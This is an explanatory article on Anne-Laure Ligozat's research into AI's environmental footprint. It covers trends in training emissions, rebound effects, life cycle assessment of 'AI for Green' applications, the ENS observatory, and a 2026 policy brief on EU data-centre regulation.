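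Ligozat and her co-authors also tested whether cleaner electricity could reverse the trend. They simulated cutting its carbon intensity by 25% a year from 2019, for a total cut of 82% by 2025. Even then, the carbon footprint of training kept rising. Such cuts could not continue indefinitely, since even the cleanest national grids still emit 15 to 20 g per kWh, and they would not reduce the impact of making the hardware.

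### Is it a rebound effect?

Morand and colleagues interpret these trends as a sign of the rebound effect, a risk raised earlier in the ten rules. Developers who get more computation from each kilowatt-hour would build larger models instead of saving electricity. The data fit this idea, since the cards have become exponentially more efficient, yet the models trained on the most efficient cards tended to use the most energy.

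But this correlation can't show that efficiency caused the growth. Newer cards are more efficient and newer models are larger, so the two would rise together even if investment or competition between companies were the real cause. To measure a rebound, researchers would have to estimate how large the models would have become if the cards had not improved. Some rebound is likely, since developers could hardly have afforded today's largest training runs on the cards of 2013, but the study does not show how much of the growth is due to rebound. The paper mostly calls its results "consistent with" a rebound effect, though it also claims to explain what drives the growth.

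Their evidence on software is weaker. They measure its efficiency by the number of calculations per parameter, and find that this has stayed level or risen, although better methods should have reduced it. But for a language model, this number mostly reflects how much training text the developers used. A small model trained on a lot of text scores badly, even if it performs as well as a much larger one and uses less energy to run. A fair test would compare the energy needed to reach the same level of performance.

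Google researchers had a comparison closer to that one in mind when they argued the opposite. In 2022, an article by David Patterson and colleagues predicted in its title that the carbon footprint of machine learning training "will plateau, then shrink". They argued that efficient model designs, newer processors, well-run data centres and cleaner locations could greatly reduce the emissions from training. Both sides can be right about their own question, because the emissions needed to reach a given result can fall while total emissions rise as developers pursue better results.

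The total footprint matters more for the climate than the footprint of a given result, and the evidence on the total favours Ligozat and her co-authors. They point out that Patterson and colleagues found AI's share of Google's energy use to be constant while the company's total use was growing, so AI's own use was growing too. Rottenberg and colleagues report that Google's emissions rose by 54% between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's by 23.4% between 2020 and 2024. These figures cover everything the companies do, so they don't show how much of the rise came from training.

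Companies have also reported large gains in efficiency per query. In August 2025 Google stated that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. BLOOM's figure of 4 watt-hours per request is therefore no guide to the energy use of a modern commercial service. But total energy use also depends on the number of queries, and it would not fall if they grew 33-fold over the same period.

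The trend study covers only training and acknowledges that use has a greater impact over a model's life. How much greater is uncertain, and depends on the application and on what researchers count. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 article in which Facebook's researchers put inference at 70% of the power used for AI, training at 20% and experiments at 10%. But Luccioni and colleagues cite research from the same company in which inference accounted for about a third of the carbon footprint, and data management, storage and training for the rest.

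The study also leaves out the trial runs before the final one, which can account for at least half of the total. It covers only notable models whose developers disclosed enough information, so it can show that the footprint of training prominent models has grown, but not how much the whole sector emits. This evidence does not justify the 2024 paper's conclusion that the environmental impact of AI "cannot be reduced without reducing AI activities". The newer paper's claim that efficiency alone does not ensure sustainability is more defensible.

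The trend study's estimates for individual models can be far off. For BLOOM, it gives 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80. The authors attribute the gap to their use of the world's average electricity mix, which they chose because Epoch AI lists BLOOM as an international collaboration, although the training took place in France. Their hardware assumptions probably contributed as well. They assume that servers last three years and are busy half the time, which would raise MLCA's estimate for BLOOM's manufacturing from 15 tonnes to about 51. Such errors matter less for the trend, because it depends on differences of several orders of magnitude between models.

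### What happens to old equipment

None of these estimates includes the end of the hardware's life, because there is too little data. *A comprehensive review of the end-of-life modeling in LCAs of digital equipment* (Ficher, Bauer and Ligozat, 2024) examines how 26 academic and industrial sources dealt with this phase and finds no consensus. Most results suggested that it has a low impact compared with the other phases, but the paper warns that this can be a product of the method.

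The problem is how to account for recycling. When a recycler recovers copper from an old server and a factory uses it in a new one, an assessor has to decide which server gets the credit. The "substitution" approach credits the old server for the mining that its copper makes unnecessary. This credit can offset the pollution from treating the waste, making the server's end of life appear almost harmless. An earlier preprint of the review identified toxicity to people and ecosystems as the most critical impact of digital waste, which a carbon footprint does not measure.

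The credit also assumes that recycling works well. In her slides *End of life of ICT* (Ligozat, 2024), Ligozat shows how much the recycling rate depends on its definition. About 75% of collected material remains after sorting, but this is only around 36% of all end-of-life material, because much of it is never collected. She gives no figure for the share that replaces new material on the market. Her first recommendation to universities and laboratories is to avoid producing waste by keeping equipment longer, repairing it and passing it on. Ficher and colleagues recommend that future assessments explain their recycling credits, use first-hand data and include informal waste collection.

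Developers could fill the gaps in the data on training much more easily. Morand and colleagues propose that every paper presenting a model include a short standard table with eight items: the training time, the model and number of graphics cards, the server's configuration, how fully the hardware was used, and the data centre's type, efficiency and location. They think a carbon figure alone isn't enough, because other researchers often can't reproduce it. With the table, researchers could recalculate the footprint whenever better data on manufacturing or electricity became available.

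## Does AI help the environment, in her view, and what are her current roles?

Ligozat thinks AI can help the environment in some applications, but that researchers have rarely shown this because they tend to count the environmental benefits and leave out the impact of the AI itself. Since 2021 she has argued for judging these applications more fully. She has done much of this work with Aurélie Bugeau, a professor of computer science at the University of Bordeaux, and the two now direct an observatory in Paris on AI's environmental footprint.

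### With AI minus without AI

*Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021), which Ligozat wrote with Bugeau, Julien Lefèvre and Jacques Combaz, sets out the method. The journal *Sustainability* published a version in 2022. The paper is about "AI for Green", or AI applications intended to reduce environmental damage. Other researchers had measured the energy AI uses or described the environmental problems it might solve, but had not combined all the harms and benefits in one calculation.

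The calculation is a subtraction:

net impact = LCA(M₂) − LCA(M₁)

M₁ is the application without AI and M₂ is the same application with it. LCA stands for life cycle assessment. A negative result means that AI reduces the impact. Both versions have to deliver the same service, such as heating one square metre to 20 °C for a year. Otherwise a building could show a lower impact just because it was colder.

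The paper's main example is a smart building, for which it gives no figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that heating a building emits 10,000 kg of CO2e a year, smart controls cut this by 10%, and the sensors, thermostats, network and servers add 300 kg.

| Impact per year | Without AI | With AI: the building | With AI: the digital equipment | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon (kg CO2e) | 10,000 | 9,000 | 300 | −700 |
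| Metal depletion (g antimony equivalent) | 50 | 50 | 20 | +20 |

A study that ignored the digital equipment would report a saving of 1,000 kg instead of 700 kg. It would also miss that the smart building does worse on metals.

Ligozat and her co-authors keep the indicators separate because combining them requires a value judgement about how much metal is worth how much carbon. For the same reason, they object to a formula from a 2021 report on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), which expresses every cost and benefit in dollars. If an AI application protects wildlife, people will want to know how many species it could save and how much its chips harm biodiversity, but a single dollar figure would combine these effects with the cost of the electricity.

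The environmental assessment counts the whole life cycle of the smart thermostats, because they serve only this building, but only a share of a shared server's. Some environmental impacts don't come from computing. For example, an autonomous car may carry a laser sensor on its roof, which increases air resistance.

### Why a good result is only a potential gain

Ligozat and her co-authors sort AI's impacts into three orders, a classification they took from earlier research on digital technology. First-order impacts come from making, running and disposing of the equipment. Second-order impacts come from applying AI, such as the reduction in heating. Third-order impacts are the wider changes in behaviour, technology and society that follow.

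The subtraction covers only the first two orders, because it assumes that everything else stays the same. In the illustration, if the occupants turn up the thermostat because their bills are lower, and this adds 800 kg of CO2e, the building emits 100 kg more than it did without AI. They could also spend the savings on flights. Both are rebound effects, which are why the paper calls the gains of AI for Green "only potential".

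Ligozat (2023), in *Côté obscur de l'IA* ("The dark side of AI"), applied the same reasoning to road traffic. An AI system that smooths traffic saves fuel, but it also saves drivers time, so some may move further from work, which would spread towns out. The AI needs new sensors and connected devices, and it prolongs a transport system built around cars, when the alternative might have been public transport or cycling. Researchers call this last effect path dependence.

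However, rebound can also occur without AI. A well-insulated building is cheaper to heat, so its occupants may turn up the thermostat. Rebound alone is therefore no reason to prefer insulation to smart controls. Path dependence is a better reason for caution about some AI projects, since the risk depends on which system the AI improves.

Large deployments are also harder to assess. One smart building has no noticeable effect on demand for lithium or cobalt, but millions might lead companies to open less productive mines or run more fossil-fuel power plants. Ordinary ("attributional") LCA assigns each product a share of the existing economy's impacts. For large deployments, the paper recommends "consequential" LCA, which models how the economy would change in response and is much more complex.

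### What the climate papers had measured

To see how researchers evaluated AI for Green in practice, the team examined papers cited in *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by David Rolnick, Priya Donti and 20 others. They chose mostly fields that the survey had marked as "High Leverage", and graded each cited paper from a to f:

- **a:** no mention of an environmental gain
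- **b:** a general mention
- **c:** a few words, with no figures or only an indirect estimate
- **d:** an estimate of the energy saved, ignoring the AI itself
- **e:** the same, but counting the energy the AI uses
- **f:** a full comparison of life cycle assessments

About half of the papers contained no environmental evaluation, although they were about tackling climate change. Many others gave only an indirect measure, such as the program's running time. A few estimated the gain, mostly as energy saved. None counted the impacts of the AI service, so none reached the top two grades.

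The review is good evidence about researchers' habits, but it can't show that the applications fail to help the environment. Many technical papers introduce a method and leave its deployment to others. The missing impacts may also be small, since a modest model on an existing server could use far less energy than it saves. Ligozat and colleagues themselves cite a favourable 2020 study of a heating system that adapts to when people are at home. The study left out the computation needed to learn the occupants' habits, but it assessed the smart thermostats over their whole life and found that they would almost always save more energy than they required.

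### The case for AI

Rolnick and his co-authors argued that machine learning could be a powerful tool for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. They described how it would fill particular gaps, in areas from electricity grids to disaster management, alongside work in other fields. They did not present it as a solution on its own, and they mentioned rebound effects.

In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions, far more than it expected data centres to emit. But it also warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption, and that rebound effects could cancel part of the savings.

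French institutions and media have made more cautious versions of this case. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, accepts in its study *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) that improvements made possible by AI could offset part of the pressure on resources. Boursorama's *Derrière l'empreinte carbone de l'IA, un possible outil pour le climat* (2026) contrasts the technology sector's rising emissions with AI's potential to improve power grids and weather forecasts.

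### Her reply

Ligozat had set out her objections to such estimates before the IEA published its own. In the 2023 talk she drew on a 2022 article by Aina Rasoldier, Combaz and others about studies that claim climate benefits for digital technology. These studies often leave out the equipment's life cycle or the indirect effects. Their results depend on the scenario they use for comparison, which may be unrealistic. They are also disconnected from scenarios for the whole economy, so they can add up incompatible measures. For example, AI can't save fuel on a car journey that remote work has already eliminated.

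She concluded that assessments of AI for Green should use at least an LCA and include as many indirect effects as possible. Her criteria for AI projects start with whether AI is necessary at all. The first question in a decision chart she made with Sasha Luccioni is "Do you really need to use ML/AI?", and the chart ends there if the answer is no.

*Comment évaluer les impacts écologiques d’un projet en IA ?* (Ligozat, 2024) connects this question to a specification for "frugal AI" that AFNOR, the French standards body, published the same year. An efficient service does the same task with fewer resources, while a frugal one uses AI only where necessary, and its designers question the need it serves and aim to stay within planetary limits. The specification covers all three orders of impact.

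The two sides have more in common than this exchange suggests. Both accept that AI has useful applications and that its indirect effects matter. In her talks, Ligozat uses a diagram of the three orders from a 2021 paper by Lynn Kaack and colleagues, and four of that paper's six authors had also co-written the climate survey. Luccioni co-wrote the survey too, before she and Ligozat measured BLOOM's footprint.

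They differ mainly over what to assume when nobody has measured the net effect. The IEA's figure shows that the potential is large enough to be worth pursuing, but not that any particular project will achieve a saving. Ligozat's test judges each application separately, so the savings from a heating controller can't be credited to a chatbot. Its weakness is that third-order impacts are very hard to quantify, so a sceptic could always ask for more evidence, and a useful project might wait indefinitely for approval.

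In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) take a stronger position than Ligozat's paper. They argue that standardised assessments of life cycle and systemic risks should be a condition for releasing models and deploying them on a large scale. They acknowledge that their focus on risks may make the report seem pessimistic about technology.

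### Future scenarios and digital farming

If governments plan to rely on digital technology to reach their climate targets, its own footprint affects whether the plans will work. In *How digital will the future be?* (2023), Bugeau and Ligozat examined 35 scenarios from 14 studies of possible futures. All the scenarios included digital technology, but only a few questioned how people would use it or considered the materials it requires. In *Méthodes d'évaluation de l'empreinte de l'IA* (2025), Ligozat and Bugeau added that AI appears in most scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality.

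The finding concerns what the scenario writers considered, so it doesn't show that the scenarios are unachievable. Bugeau and Ligozat treated the omission as a gap in research. In 2024 they presented the analysis in Nantes at a conference on "undone computer science", meaning questions the field neglects.

In a 2024 study, Ligozat, Pierre La Rocca and Gaël Guennebaud examined farming, where people often expect digital tools to help the environment. They estimated the carbon footprint of equipping farms with digital devices, accounting for differences in farm size. Footprints varied widely between devices. The more complex ones had larger footprints, which better performance or larger-scale use did not always offset. The study covers only first-order impacts, so it leaves open whether the devices prevent more emissions than they cause.

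### The Observatory

Ligozat and Bugeau are the scientific directors of the Observatory on AI's Environmental Footprint. It belongs to the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a leading university institution in Paris. Théophile Lenoir, who coordinates it, and Constance de Leusse, the institute's executive director, make up the project team. AI and Society Institute's *Observatory on AI’s Environmental Footprint* lists four research aims:

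- assessing what the renewal of data centre infrastructure means for the environment
- evaluating AI's indirect effects and the limits of quantifying them
- broadening the scope of assessments and the range of indicators
- identifying ways to reduce the impacts

The second and third aims continue the programme of the 2021 paper.

Capgemini, a French consulting and IT services company, sponsors the Observatory. The company sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Two of its employees took part in the expert workshop behind the Observatory's first policy brief. The brief states that its conclusions are solely those of its authors. It mainly calls for more disclosure and wider regulation, which Capgemini would not obviously want.

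The Observatory held its first annual conference on 10 December 2025. The AI and Society Institute's *Workshop on AI & Sustainability*, a programme probably for the same event, lists Ligozat and Bugeau as giving the welcome remarks. The speakers included Luccioni, who described the two sides of the debate in her abstract, AI's benefits for the environment and its harms, and promised to "explain why they are wrong".

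### A brief on European law

*Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, a brief published in May 2026, presents the results of the workshop. Ligozat co-wrote it with Lenoir, Bugeau and Ana Valdivia, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who led the discussion. The brief examines the Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU law most closely related to AI's energy use. Since 2024, the directive has required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report figures such as their energy and water use every year.

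The authors welcome the reporting and consider the threshold relatively low, so it covers many sites. They then identify three kinds of gap.

The first concerns indicators. Operators don't have to report greenhouse gas emissions or the impacts of manufacturing their equipment, and the water figures don't account for local scarcity.

The authors also consider the directive's scope too narrow. It does not cover services hosted outside the EU, although a French government study estimated that data centres abroad host 53% of the country's digital use. It also does not cover planned data centres, users' devices or networks.

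Finally, the directive sets no targets for reducing data centres' energy use or emissions. The authors call regulating how data centres are used "a thorny regulatory challenge". They suggest that public institutions could start a discussion about which uses deserve priority when energy is limited, and that operators could report what their computing power is for, beginning with the economic sector. Without this information, a government facing an electricity shortage would not know which data centres to keep running. The authors do not say which uses should come first, which would be the hardest part to agree on.

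Projections of demand affect how urgent this looks. The brief cites the Shift Project's estimate that data centres worldwide could use 1,500 TWh of electricity in 2030, and gives the IEA's 2026 projection of 950 TWh only in a footnote. Ligozat and Bugeau are not neutral on the first figure, because they had helped to write the think tank's interim report on AI, published for consultation in March 2025 (Baudoin, Bugeau and colleagues, 2025). The brief does warn that all these estimates are only orders of magnitude.

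ENS's *Observatory on the Environmental Impact of AI* announced that the brief's findings would be presented at a French Senate hearing on 27 May 2026, but did not name a speaker. That September, the Senate's committee on regional planning and sustainable development published its own report on AI's footprint, which recommended developing frugal AI, among other things, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA* (2026). It is unclear whether the brief influenced the senators, since frugal AI was already an established idea in France and other public bodies were also working on AI's environmental impact. The telecoms regulator Arcep (2026), for example, made better measurement of that impact its first area for action in a report that May.

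### Other public work

Ligozat has also criticised weak evidence on her own side of the debate. In their 2025 talk, she and Bugeau traced the widely repeated estimate that one exchange with a language model uses 3 watt-hours. It came from a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that such an exchange would likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The researcher Alex de Vries multiplied a 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. The remark was about cost, not energy, and his estimate is over 12 times what Google reported for a typical Gemini prompt in 2025.

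Ligozat and Bugeau found that estimates of the whole AI sector's environmental impacts varied widely, rarely came with an analysis of their uncertainty and covered only computing servers. They still saw a consensus that the impacts are growing. They advised that academic papers and the media "should be more careful on data", including who produced it and when.

In 2025 Ligozat also contributed to a manifesto on computing's responsibility for climate change. It came out of a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. She takes no position on other AI risks, such as the loss of human control over advanced systems, in her talks from 2023 to 2025 or in the policy brief.
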